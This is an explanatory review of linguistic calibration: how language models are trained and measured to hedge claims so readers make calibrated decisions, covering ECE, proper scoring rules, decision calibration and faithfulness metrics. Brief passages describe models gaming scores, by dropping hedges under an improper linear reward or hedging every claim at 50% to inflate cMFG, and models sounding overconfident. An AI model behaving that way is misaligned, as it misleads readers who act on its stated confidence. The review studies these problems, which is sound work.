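# Linguistic calibration: training language models to hedge so that readers can make calibrated predictions

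## Calibration, hedged language and the reader

A language model is linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can form predictions whose probabilities match how often those predictions come true. Unless the model is always right, its text needs hedges, which signal how sure the speaker is in words ("probably") or numbers ("a 70% chance"). Band, Li and colleagues (2024) gave this form of the definition in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, along with a method for training a model towards it.

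Their running example is a doctor who reads a clinical note written by a model. With invented numbers, the note might come in two versions:

> The patient has condition A.

> I estimate a 60% chance that the patient has condition A. Condition B is also possible, at about 30%.

The doctor now has to choose a treatment. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) tests a standard medical model of that choice, in which a doctor treats when the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + benefit/harm). Here, benefit is the treatment's benefit to a patient who has the disease, and harm is its harm to one who doesn't. Suppose the benefit of the drug for condition B is nine times its harm, so the threshold is 10%. A doctor with the hedged note prescribes the drug, because the 30% probability of condition B is above the threshold. A doctor with the flat note has no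 reason to consider condition B, and if the hedged numbers are right, three in ten such patients miss a drug they need.

The flat note can also have the opposite effect. If the treatment for condition A does four times as much harm as good, the threshold is 80%, so the flat note leads to treatment and the hedged one leads to more tests. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives real examples of low and high thresholds. Clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Doctors follow the formula only roughly. In a survey of 41 people, nearly all practising physicians, Djulbegovic and colleagues found that fewer chose to treat as the benefit shrank relative to the harm, but a model that added regret and intuition predicted their choices better than the formula alone.

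All of this assumes that the "30%" in the note is worth something.

### Calibration and how to measure it

The usual definition comes from work on image and text classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should turn out right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for all p between 0 and 1. A single prediction is therefore neither calibrated nor miscalibrated. It takes a pile of them, such as these twenty invented ones:

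| Stated confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 | 0.25 × 0 = 0 |
| 20% | 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 |

The last column leads to the most common summary number, the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort n predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. For each bin Bₘ, take the gap between its accuracy and its average confidence, weight the gap by the bin's share of all predictions, and add up:

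ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here that comes to 0.10 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.15, so the stated confidence is off by 15 percentage points on average. A perfect score is 0.

A reliability diagram plots the same data, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every bin lies on the diagonal. The 90% bin in the table has an accuracy of 70%, so it lies below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. The 20% bin has an accuracy of 40%, so it lies above the diagonal, which indicates underconfidence. ECE doesn't distinguish between the two because it uses only the size of each gap. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin holds.

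ECE depends on how the predictions are binned, which is why *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review, recommends reporting it together with a reliability diagram. If all twenty predictions above go into one bin, average confidence is 65% and accuracy is 60%, so ECE drops from 0.15 to 0.05 even though the predictions haven't changed. A more serious weakness is that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in telling good answers from bad ones. If all twenty answers are given a confidence of 60%, ECE is exactly 0, because 12 of the 20 are right. Band and colleagues raise this case themselves and address it with reliability diagrams, where the constant forecaster appears as a single point.

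### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule, which assigns a number to a forecast based on the outcome, exposes the constant forecaster. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Two common strictly proper rules are the Brier score and the log score. For a single claim, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), so lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so higher is better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting tournament Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log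 score.

Take the forecast "60% chance of condition A". If the patient has condition A, the Brier score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and the log score is ln 0.6 = −0.51. If not, they are 0.36 and ln 0.4 = −0.92. Now suppose that 60% is the true chance, and compare the expected scores of an honest forecaster with those of someone who exaggerates. The last column adds a rule that looks just as sensible, the linear score, which pays out the probability given to whatever happened:

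| Stated chance (true chance 60%) | Expected Brier (lower is better) | Expected log (higher is better) | Expected linear (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.24 | −0.67 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.33 | −0.98 | 0.58 |
| 100% | 0.40 | −∞ | 0.60 |

Exaggerating confidence lowers the expected score under the first two rules but raises it under the linear score, so a model trained on the linear score would learn to drop its hedges. Gneiting and Raftery use the linear score as their example of an intuitive score that is not proper. The log score for a flat claim that turns out false is −∞. Real readers sometimes give the right answer a probability of zero, so Band and colleagues use the log score for training but not for evaluation.

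The twenty predictions have an average Brier score of 0.255. The forecaster who puts 60% on everything gets 0.240, and one who keeps the three groups separate but states the right number for each (70%, 60% and 40%) gets 0.225. These two forecasters both have an ECE of 0, so only the Brier score distinguishes them. However, the Brier score "mixes calibration and accuracy" (*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, 2025), so a model can improve its score just by knowing more. Studies of hedging therefore tend to report calibration and accuracy side by side.

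### Two ways of training a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning both start from a model that has already learned, from a very large body of text, to assign probabilities to the next word. SFT takes example pairs of a prompt and a desired response, and adjusts the model to make the desired response more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, some procedure gives each one a grade, called the reward, and the adjustment makes high-reward responses more probable. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the two updates are the same except that reinforcement learning weights each response by its reward. Developers usually run SFT first, as a starting point. To teach hedging with SFT, somebody has to work out the right hedge for every example in advance, whereas reinforcement learning only requires a way to grade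 the model's hedges afterwards, such as a proper scoring rule.

### Where the idea came from

In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) tested BlenderBot, a chit-chat system from Facebook, on trivia questions. It answered 4.8% of them correctly but sounded confident in 29% of its answers. Only about 14% of those confident answers were correct.

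Their repair had two parts. A small separate network, the calibrator, read BlenderBot's internal state and estimated the chance that its answer was right. A retrained version of the chatbot then rewrote the answer at a chosen level of confidence, which a special marker in its input controlled, while trying to keep the content the same. If the calibrator's estimate was above 0.375, the system asked for confident wording, and otherwise for doubtful wording. The claim that a garron is a type of lizard thus became "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard". (A garron is a pony.)

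After this, human annotators found that 38.9% of the confident answers were correct, up from 13.7%. But the repaired system gave far fewer confident answers, 72 out of 3,793 test answers compared with 1,062 for the original chatbot. The number of answers that were both confident and correct therefore fell from about 145 to 28. Mielke and colleagues reasonably call the drop in confident answers a necessary side effect for a chatbot that is so rarely right. The calibrator had an ECE of only 0.018, but a constant guess of 5% would have done about as well.

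In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had the model produce its own confidence instead of using the calibrator. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on a set of 21 arithmetic tasks, choosing arithmetic because GPT-3 and people fail on different questions, so copying human hedges would not help. To make training examples, they split the tasks into sub-tasks by difficulty, sampled 100 questions from each, and used the share GPT-3 got right as the confidence label for every question in the sub-task. They admit that this method is crude. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label because most two-digit multiplications were hard for GPT-3. They then ran SFT on about 10,000 of these examples, all of them addition and subtraction.

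Lin and colleagues then tested the model on other kinds of question. On questions with several correct answers ("Name any prime number below 208"), its Brier score was 0.220, against 0.341 for the best constant guess from the training set. Its calibration error, measured with a metric similar to ECE, was 0.164 against 0.311. It was still underconfident, because these questions were much easier than the ones it had trained on. On multiplication and division, it only matched the constant guess on the Brier score (0.155 against 0.153) and did clearly worse on calibration error (0.190 against 0.085). Lin and colleagues say that the skill generalised reasonably well to both tests. That seems generous for the second test, although the constant guess was harder to beat there because the difficulty had hardly changed from training. They also said that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring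 rule as the reward would be a more principled method, but they used SFT because OpenAI's interface made it easier.

These two papers set the pattern for much of the later work. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, reviewed 40 publications since 2022 and found that 73% only prompt a model for its confidence, 14% use SFT, and only a few use reinforcement learning. Just 16% deal with hedges that occur naturally in the text, rather than a number or phrase added to an answer. In May 2026, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* still described calibration in language as "crucial yet largely unsolved".

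### From one claim to a paragraph

BlenderBot's answer to a question and GPT-3's integer each had one level of confidence and were either right or wrong, so each fitted into one row of a table like the one above. Most requests to a language model call for answers with several claims, which can differ in both confidence and accuracy. For example, Band and colleagues asked a model they had trained for a short biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula One engineer. The biography gave a 75% chance that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, 50% that he had designed cars for Williams, Benetton and Lotus, and 90% that he had won several design awards. Elsewhere it used words instead of numbers, with "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland" and "certain" that he had had a profound impact on the sport.

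It is hard to assign a single confidence level to that paragraph. Ten independent claims at 90% each are all true only 35% of the time, and a reader who saw the label "35%" would not know which claim to doubt. Lin's labels do not help, because they need a sub-task with a known success rate, and a biography has none. The standard calibration methods for classifiers do not help either. The best known, temperature scaling, adjusts the probabilities that a model assigns to a fixed list of answers, and a paragraph has no such list. As an extra check on biographies, Band and colleagues split the text into separate claims and grade each one, but this requires someone to decide where each claim begins and ends and what number "uncertain whether" stands for.

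Band and colleagues' main solution is to grade the forecasts a reader makes from the text, instead of the text itself. The reader sees a paragraph and then a related question, such as where Byrne was born, and answers with probabilities over the possible answers, such as 50% Ireland and 50% Scotland. The tools in this section were made for forecasts like this. The reader's top answer and its probability go into the ECE table, and the result is called reader ECE. The log score of the forecast can serve as a reward, which makes the training that Lin and colleagues had thought more principled possible for whole paragraphs. Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, this way after a first round of SFT on hedged summaries of the model's own answers. When a text contains only one claim, their definition reduces to the one that Mielke and colleagues used.

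The reader can be a person or a program, and the model's calibration depends on the reader. If a model writes "likely" for claims that are true 70% of the time, it is calibrated for a doctor who takes the word to mean 70% but overconfident for a colleague who takes it to mean 90%.

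## What theory guarantees to a decision-maker

The definition of linguistic calibration has to include the reader, because the same text can be calibrated for one reader and overconfident for another. Band and colleagues therefore model the whole process from prompt to decision. A user sends the model an open-ended query q, such as a request for a clinical note, and the model writes a text z. Later the user faces a related question x ("What does this patient have?") with a true answer y. The function f represents the reader, who uses the question and the text to make a forecast f(x, z), which assigns a probability to each possible answer. For the doctor with the hedged note, the forecast might be 60% for condition A, 30% for condition B and 10% for anything else. She then picks the action with the lowest expected loss under her forecast, and her actual loss depends on that action and the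 true answer.

Definition 2.1 of Band and colleagues is short once this is in place. A language model is linguistically calibrated with respect to a reader f if f is calibrated over the joint distribution of questions, answers and texts. The definition comes in three strengths, which Band and colleagues take over from work on classifiers:

- Confidence calibration is the weakest. When the reader's top answer has probability β, it is right a fraction β of the time: P(y = top answer | top probability = β) = β.
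- Classwise calibration requires the same of every possible answer, taken one at a time: P(y = B | forecast for B = β) = β, and likewise for A and the rest.
- Distribution calibration requires it of the whole list at once. Among all cases with the forecast 60/30/10, the true answers must be split 60/30/10.

The differences matter for the doctor. Suppose 100 patients get the forecast 60/30/10, and 60 of them have condition A, but only 5 have condition B and 35 have something else. The forecast is still confidence-calibrated, because confidence calibration checks only the probability of the top answer. The drug for condition B has a benefit nine times its harm, so the doctor gives it to all 100 patients. Counting the harm as 1, she expects a net gain of 0.30 × 9 − 0.70 × 1 = 2 per patient. She actually gets 0.05 × 9 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.5. Distribution calibration rules this out, and so does classwise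 calibration if no other patients have a forecast of 30% for B.

### Acting on a calibrated forecast

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, worked out which decisions each strength of calibration provides guarantees for. They consider a decision-maker, such as a hospital, that buys forecasts from someone who doesn't know its loss function. The hospital wants to know in advance the average loss from its decisions (accurate loss estimation). It also wants minimising expected loss under the forecast to be the best policy available (no regret).

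Both follow from a single condition, which Zhao and colleagues call decision calibration. Take a family of loss functions, and all the decision rules that are optimal for some loss in the family. A forecaster is decision-calibrated for the family if, for every such loss L and every such rule,

average L(action, outcome drawn from the forecast) = average L(action, real outcome).

The hospital can compute the left side before it learns any outcomes, so the equation guarantees accurate loss estimation. No regret follows because, if the computed loss of every rule is correct, the rule with the lowest computed loss also has the lowest real loss.

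Zhao and colleagues then proved that each strength of calibration is equivalent to decision calibration for a particular family of loss functions. Distribution calibration covers every loss function. Classwise calibration covers decisions that depend on whether one answer is true, with separate losses for false alarms and misses, such as the doctor's decision about condition B. Confidence calibration covers only the choice between giving the top answer and saying "I don't know". Band and colleagues extend this to text in Theorem B.4, which shows that a reader gets both guarantees if the model is linguistically calibrated for her in one of the three senses and her loss function is in the matching family.

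The answer-or-abstain family is small enough to work through. Say a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and "I don't know" costs 0.3. Answering with confidence p has an expected cost of 1 − p, so a reader should answer only when p is above 70%. Now take claims that are true 60% of the time, and two readers whose texts give different confidence:

| Confidence in the text | Action | Loss the reader expects | Loss she incurs on average |
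|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | "I don't know" | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 100% | Gives the answer | 0 | 0.4 |

The reader who sees 100% loses 0.1 more than necessary and 0.4 more than she expected. If the loss for saying "I don't know" were 0.5 instead, both readers would answer and each would lose 0.4. False certainty would then not harm the decision, but the reader who sees 100% would still expect to lose nothing.

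In Zhao and colleagues' test on photographs of skin lesions, a neural network gave probabilities for seven conditions, and a simulated hospital used them to choose whether to treat. The hospital's real losses were generally much greater than the losses it had computed from the forecasts, and this gap was a larger problem than the quality of its decisions. After recalibration, the real and computed losses almost matched, but the decisions improved only slightly.

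Decision calibration guarantees "no regret" only in comparison with policies that are optimal for other losses in the same family, as Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task-Aware Calibration*. In the example, the reader would not do better by acting as if "I don't know" had a loss of 0.2 or 0.5. Distribution calibration gives the stronger guarantee that no policy based on the forecast alone would do better, but it is hard to achieve because the data needed to check it grow with the number of distinct forecasts. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the number of actions a decision-maker can choose from. Band and colleagues instead measure the weaker property of confidence calibration.

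### What reader ECE measures

They measure it with reader ECE, the ordinary ECE applied to the reader's top answers. They use 20 bins for question-answering tests with a simulated reader and 10 for the others.

In the answer-or-abstain problem, reader ECE bounds both kinds of harm. If the reader answers in a bin where her confidence is p and her accuracy is a, she expects to lose 1 − p but loses 1 − a on average, so her surprise is the gap between p and a. Her action is wrong only if her threshold lies between p and a, and her regret, the extra loss from the wrong action, is then at most the same gap. In the table above, the gap was 0.4 and the regret was 0.1. Averaged over the bins, neither surprise nor regret can exceed the ECE, apart from small errors due to grouping unequal forecasts.

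*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives a looser upper bound for other decisions about a yes/no event. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, the loss from miscalibration in the worst possible decision problem is between ECE² and 2 × ECE. With an ECE of 0.1, a decision-maker facing that problem loses between 0.01 and 0.2, and most others lose less. In Hu and Wu's example, it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 40%, and on 80% of the days with a forecast of 60%. The ECE is 0.2, but somebody who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% loses nothing, because the forecast and the actual frequency of rain are always on the same side of 50%.

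The guarantee also depends on binning the forecasts. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proved that no measure can both bound the regret of a reader who acts on exact probabilities and be estimated reliably from a sample. If every forecast in the sample is a different number, each comes with just one outcome, and in hindsight there is always a better action for each, even when the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The problem goes away if the reader rounds the forecasts before acting, and twice the ECE of the rounded forecasts then bounds her regret. Rounding seems a mild requirement for people who read phrases like "about 75%".

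A more serious limit is that reader ECE, the headline metric, uses only the top answer. It can therefore be zero for the doctor who gives 100 patients the drug for condition B, even though the doctor harms them on average. A large part of the case for hedging is that it helps with decisions of this type, where a less likely possibility is worth acting on.

There is also some evidence that ECE is a poor guide to how much recalibration helps. Tomov and colleagues recalibrated four open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on tasks such as grading answers, choosing whether to call a tool, and choosing whether to answer or abstain. They computed ECE from repeated samples of each model's answers, without a separate reader. ECE was mostly uncorrelated with the improvement from recalibration, whereas a measure based on each task's loss function predicted the improvement well.

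### From thresholds to the Brier score

A developer rarely knows how much an answer of "I don't know" harms each reader. One solution is to average over all possible levels of harm, which gives the Brier score.

Let β be the cost of abstaining, anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal weight. A reader with confidence p abstains when β is below 1 − p and answers otherwise. If the claim is true, she loses something only when she abstains, and the average loss is

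∫₀^(1−p) β dβ = (1 − p)²/2.

If the claim is false, she has the same abstention costs, plus a loss of 1 whenever she answers, which happens for a share p of the values of β. That adds up to (1 − p)²/2 + p = (1 + p²)/2. With v = 1 for a true claim and v = 0 for a false one, both cases fit into one formula:

average loss = ½(p − v)² + ½(1 − v).

The first term is half the Brier score. The second is half the error rate, which the stated confidence doesn't affect. For claims that are true 60% of the time, stating 60% confidence gives an average loss of 0.32, and stating 100% gives 0.40.

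*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to design a reward. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1, where t is the confidence the user requires. This reward is 1 minus twice the loss above, with t = 1 − β, so the problem is the same. Averaged over t, the reward is v − (p − v)², or correctness minus the Brier score. The model can therefore increase its reward both by knowing more and by reporting its confidence honestly.

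The averaging replaced a more direct method that failed. That method put a randomly chosen threshold t into each training prompt and penalized mistakes by t/(1 − t). The refusal rate barely changed with the threshold, and the model refused too often even at t = 0, where mistakes carry no penalty. In the averaged version, the model states its confidence p, and a rule applied afterwards withholds the answer if p is below t.

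Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems. Their main metric averages the ratio of right to wrong answers over all thresholds and compares it with the ratio when the model answers everything. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard mathematics problems, the logarithm of this improvement was 0.806 for the small model and 0.207 for GPT-5. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio rose about 2.2-fold for the small model and 1.2-fold for GPT-5. The comparison favors the small model, which had trained on this kind of problem with this kind of reward, and the metric is relative to each model's own starting point. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions unlike anything in the training, was a fairer test. The small model's calibration error there was similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its accuracy was much lower.

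Weighting all thresholds equally is one choice, and other weightings produce other scores. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the general theorem, which Schervish proved in 1989, that every sufficiently regular proper score for a yes/no event is a weighted average of losses at different thresholds, and that every such average is a proper score. The log score gives a threshold c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is very large near 0 and 1, so it gives the most weight to the losses of readers who act on slight suspicions or demand near certainty. Wu and colleagues also tried a reward of this type, with the extremes cut off to keep it finite.

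How the stakes are scaled has a similar effect. *BAS* (2026) proposes a score for answer-or-abstain decisions that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, without Wu and colleagues' rescaling. Averaging the score evenly over t gives p for a correct answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. The penalty for a confident error has no limit, because the large stakes at high t give cautious users more weight. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports large negative values on this score for methods that put near-maximal confidence on failed attempts. ECE penalises such overconfidence only in proportion to the gap between confidence and accuracy.

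For a known use, it may be better not to average over everything. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, discuss the objection that the ordinary Brier score includes thresholds no clinician would use. Their answer is to average only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20% for some biopsies. (They state that the full average equals the Brier score. It equals half of it, as *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) has it, though the ranking of models is the same.)

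### Where the guarantees stop

These results all hold for one reader function f, and only for the distribution of questions on which that reader is calibrated. Suppose a model writes "70%" on every claim, and is right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. If there are equally many of each, it is perfectly calibrated overall. Now consider a specialist who asks only the hard questions, and who loses 1 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for saying "I don't know". She will answer every time because she expects an average loss of 0.3, but her actual average loss will be 0.5, which is worse than abstaining. Band and colleagues assume in their theory that training uses the real distribution of queries and related questions, but in practice they train on trivia, so whether the calibration holds on other questions has to be tested by experiment. Definition 2.1 also doesn't require multicalibration,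 a stronger property that means calibration within every group of cases that an algorithm of limited complexity can pick out. Multicalibration would help the specialist if hard questions form such a group.

Even on the right distribution, the guarantee holds only on average. Zhao and colleagues stress that a hospital can rely on it for its patients as a group but can't extend it to any one patient.

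Theorem B.4 also assumes that, once the question is fixed, the query and the text carry no more information about the answer. This is harmless for trivia, where each question has one fixed answer, but more of a problem when the question is whether a patient will recover and the text affects the treatment.

The most important limit is that the constant forecaster of the previous section, who puts 60% on everything and is right 60% of the time, meets even the strongest definition for yes/no claims. If "I don't know" carries a loss of 0.3, her reader never answers and always loses 0.3. Another text might give 95% to half the claims and 25% to the other half, with the claims in each half true at those rates. Overall accuracy is still 60%, but the reader answers the first half and abstains on the second, for an average loss of 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.175. Neither reader has any regret, because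 regret compares only different uses of the same forecast. To keep forecasts informative, Zhao and colleagues also require that their recalibration method not worsen the squared error.

Tomov and colleagues show how much this can matter. In their answer-or-abstain tests, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost a third of a point and abstaining earned 0. On SimpleQA, three of the four models scored between −0.18 and −0.20 when they acted on their raw confidence. After recalibration they scored 0.00, the same as a model that never answers. On TriviaQA, where the models knew more, recalibration raised scores by 0 to 0.05. Recalibration kept the models from answering when that would lose points on average, but it couldn't help them distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

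### Does training on a proper score produce calibration?

Band and colleagues use the log score of the reader's forecast as the training reward. Because that score is strictly proper, a model that gets the highest possible expected reward leads its reader to forecast the true distribution over answers, which implies distribution calibration. For trivia, though, the true distribution puts 100% on one answer, so a model would have to know every answer to reach this optimum, and no model of any size does.

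Short of the optimum, a better score does not always mean better calibration. On questions with two possible answers, a model that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has an average log score of −0.67. A model that always states 90% and is right 80% of the time is overconfident by 10 points but scores better, at −0.54. Band and colleagues acknowledge that a proper score does not guarantee calibration when a model is only near the optimum. They rely on experience with classifiers, where adjusting the probabilities to optimise a proper score usually brings confidence into line with accuracy.

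In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) explain why optimizing a proper loss usually produces a calibrated model. The overconfident model in the example could raise its score from −0.54 to −0.50 by writing "80%" wherever it now writes "90%", without learning anything new. More generally, they prove that for any strictly proper score, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its outputs would improve its expected score. Training can therefore produce a calibrated predictor that is still far from optimal, as long as it has exhausted the easy gains from relabelling.

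A model can be badly miscalibrated even when it has the best score its type can achieve. Błasiok and colleagues construct an example using logistic regression, a simple method that fits an S-shaped curve. The true probability is 0% when the single input x is below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. A smooth curve can't match the two steps, so the best-scoring curve is badly miscalibrated. Logistic regression can also produce a flat line at 50%, which would be perfectly calibrated but scores worse.

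A second theorem covers predictors that are only nearly calibrated. It uses smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that doesn't jump when forecasts shift slightly, and considers only relabellings that are smooth in a similar sense. If the best such relabelling would improve the Brier score by g, the smooth calibration error is at most √g, so if g is 0.01, the error is at most 0.1. A related bound holds for the log score.

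Błasiok and colleagues think large neural networks plausibly meet the condition, since a network with an extra layer or two could compute the relabelling and would learn to do so in training. They call part of this argument speculative. The condition also has to hold on new data, not just on the training examples. This is consistent with the overconfidence Guo and colleagues found in image classifiers that had fitted small training sets almost perfectly.

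The argument applies only in part to hedged text. A language model can surely learn the relabelling that the theorem needs, such as writing "80%" in place of "90%". But the theorem assumes a predictor that outputs a probability directly, whereas here the score depends on the forecast a reader forms from the text. If she forms the same forecast from "probably" as from "almost certainly", switching between them doesn't change the score, so training doesn't reward choosing the right one. Reinforcement learning also works from noisy samples of the reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, so it may stop while simple relabelling would still improve the score. This can be tested by fitting a relabelling of the reader's forecasts on one set of questions and checking whether it improves the log score on another.

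## Measurements of how models hedge without special training

Most measurements of how models hedge without special training compare how sure a model sounds with how consistently it answers. For example, if a model names a different birthplace each time someone asks where a particular person was born, it should sound unsure. This comparison doesn't require an answer key because it doesn't check whether the answers are true.

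### Comparing wording with consistency

The method comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. They give each claim in a response two numbers between 0 and 1:

- Intrinsic confidence is how consistently the model makes the claim. They ask the model the same question 20 more times and take the share of answers that don't contradict the claim.
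- Decisiveness is how sure the claim sounds, defined as the probability that someone would give it after reading only the response. In practice, another language model estimates this number.

The faithfulness of a response with n claims is 1 minus the average gap between the two:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose a model writes "Rory Byrne is a Formula One engineer. He was born in Ireland." With invented samples, the calculation looks like this:

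| Claim | Samples that contradict it | Intrinsic confidence | Decisiveness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrne is a Formula One engineer | 0 of 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Byrne was born in Ireland | 9 of 20 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

The average gap is 0.225, so faithfulness is 0.775. If the second sentence were "I think he was born in Ireland, but I'm not sure", with a decisiveness of 0.5, faithfulness would rise to 0.975.

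A plain average of these scores is misleadingly high for models that give consistent answers. A model that never hedges scores exactly its average intrinsic confidence, which can reach 0.95 if its answers hardly ever vary. Yona and colleagues therefore sort responses into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the bins with equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG).

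They give 0.5 as the baseline for wording that has nothing to do with confidence. That is right for a model that never hedges, but other strategies that ignore confidence score higher:

| Wording | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Every claim stated flatly (decisiveness 1) | 0.50 |
| Decisiveness drawn evenly at random between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| Every claim hedged at 50% | 0.75 |
| Decisiveness equal to intrinsic confidence | 1.00 |

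A model can therefore raise its score from 0.5 to 0.75 by hedging every claim equally, which doesn't help readers tell which claims to doubt. To show that hedges have become more informative, a study also needs a measure such as the correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Google's Gemini on two sets of factual questions. Without an instruction to hedge, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Yet even the most consistent model had an average confidence of only 0.8 on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and works. An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA to 0.70, but adding examples to the instruction lowered it to 0.53. GPT-4 reached 0.63 with examples, and every other combination stayed below 0.6. Even in two of the best cases, decisiveness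 and confidence were only weakly correlated.

### Truth and consistency as targets

Byrne was in fact born in South Africa. The hedged response about Ireland still scores 0.975, because faithfulness takes no account of truth.

A hedge can express either the chance that a claim is true, as linguistic calibration requires, or how consistently the model gives the same answer. The two differ most when a model is consistently wrong. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has learned conspiracy theories from its training text. If it gives the same false answer 20 times out of 20, it gets a perfect faithfulness score for stating that answer without a hedge. A reader who trusts the statement assigns a probability of 100% to a false claim. If the model is right on only one in ten questions of this kind, calibration requires it to write something like "there is a 10% chance".

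They prefer consistency as the target for two reasons. One is honesty, since a heavy hedge would misrepresent the state of a model that always gives the same answer. The other is feasibility, since a model that can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones can make its hedges match its average accuracy only by hedging every answer equally, while its consistency is always available to report.

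Hedges that follow a model's consistency vary from claim to claim, but the variation helps a reader only if consistent answers are more often true, which they generally are. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) collected published results on how well confidence measures separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual metric, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. Most results on factual questions were between 0.70 and 0.85, and one measure of consistency averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task.

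Consistency is therefore a useful but unreliable guide to truth. The 2026 paper calls the remaining confident errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. However, a developer can warn readers about them without adding knowledge. Suppose claims with 20 out of 20 agreement are true 85% of the time. A model that writes "85%" on each is calibrated, although it loses 0.15 in faithfulness. This note is better for the doctor choosing a treatment, because her losses depend on what the patient has, not on how often the model would repeat its answer.

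### What prompting achieves

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of faithfulness. It tested 16 models on 10 datasets, which ranged from trivia to mathematics and common sense, with 1,000 questions from each. It also compared its judge's decisiveness scores with human ratings of the same hedges, using 300 short answers with added hedges. The scores correlated at 0.67 with the human ratings, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 setup. The older numbers therefore rest on a rather poor measure of how sure an answer sounds to people.

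Without an instruction to hedge, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of four simple instructions, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. The second range is on the high side because Liu and colleagues picked the best instruction for each model and dataset after seeing the scores. The wording of the instruction made little difference. Liu and colleagues also tried 12 more elaborate strategies, such as step-by-step reasoning and promises of a reward, on five models. The highest average for any model was 0.66.

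MetaFaith, the paper's own method, did better. Its prompt describes the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging language. On PopQA, it raised GPT-4o-Mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to between 0.72 and 0.74. Much of the gain came from the examples, since both models reached about 0.69 when the prompt included the examples but not the description. Human annotators preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from a simple instruction 83% of the time.

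A model that hedged every claim at 50% would score exactly 0.75, the same as the best score. GPT-4o-Mini may not have done this, but neither cMFG nor the annotators' preference for the hedged answers can rule it out. With the simple instructions, the correlation across datasets between a model's average decisiveness and its average confidence was mostly close to zero.

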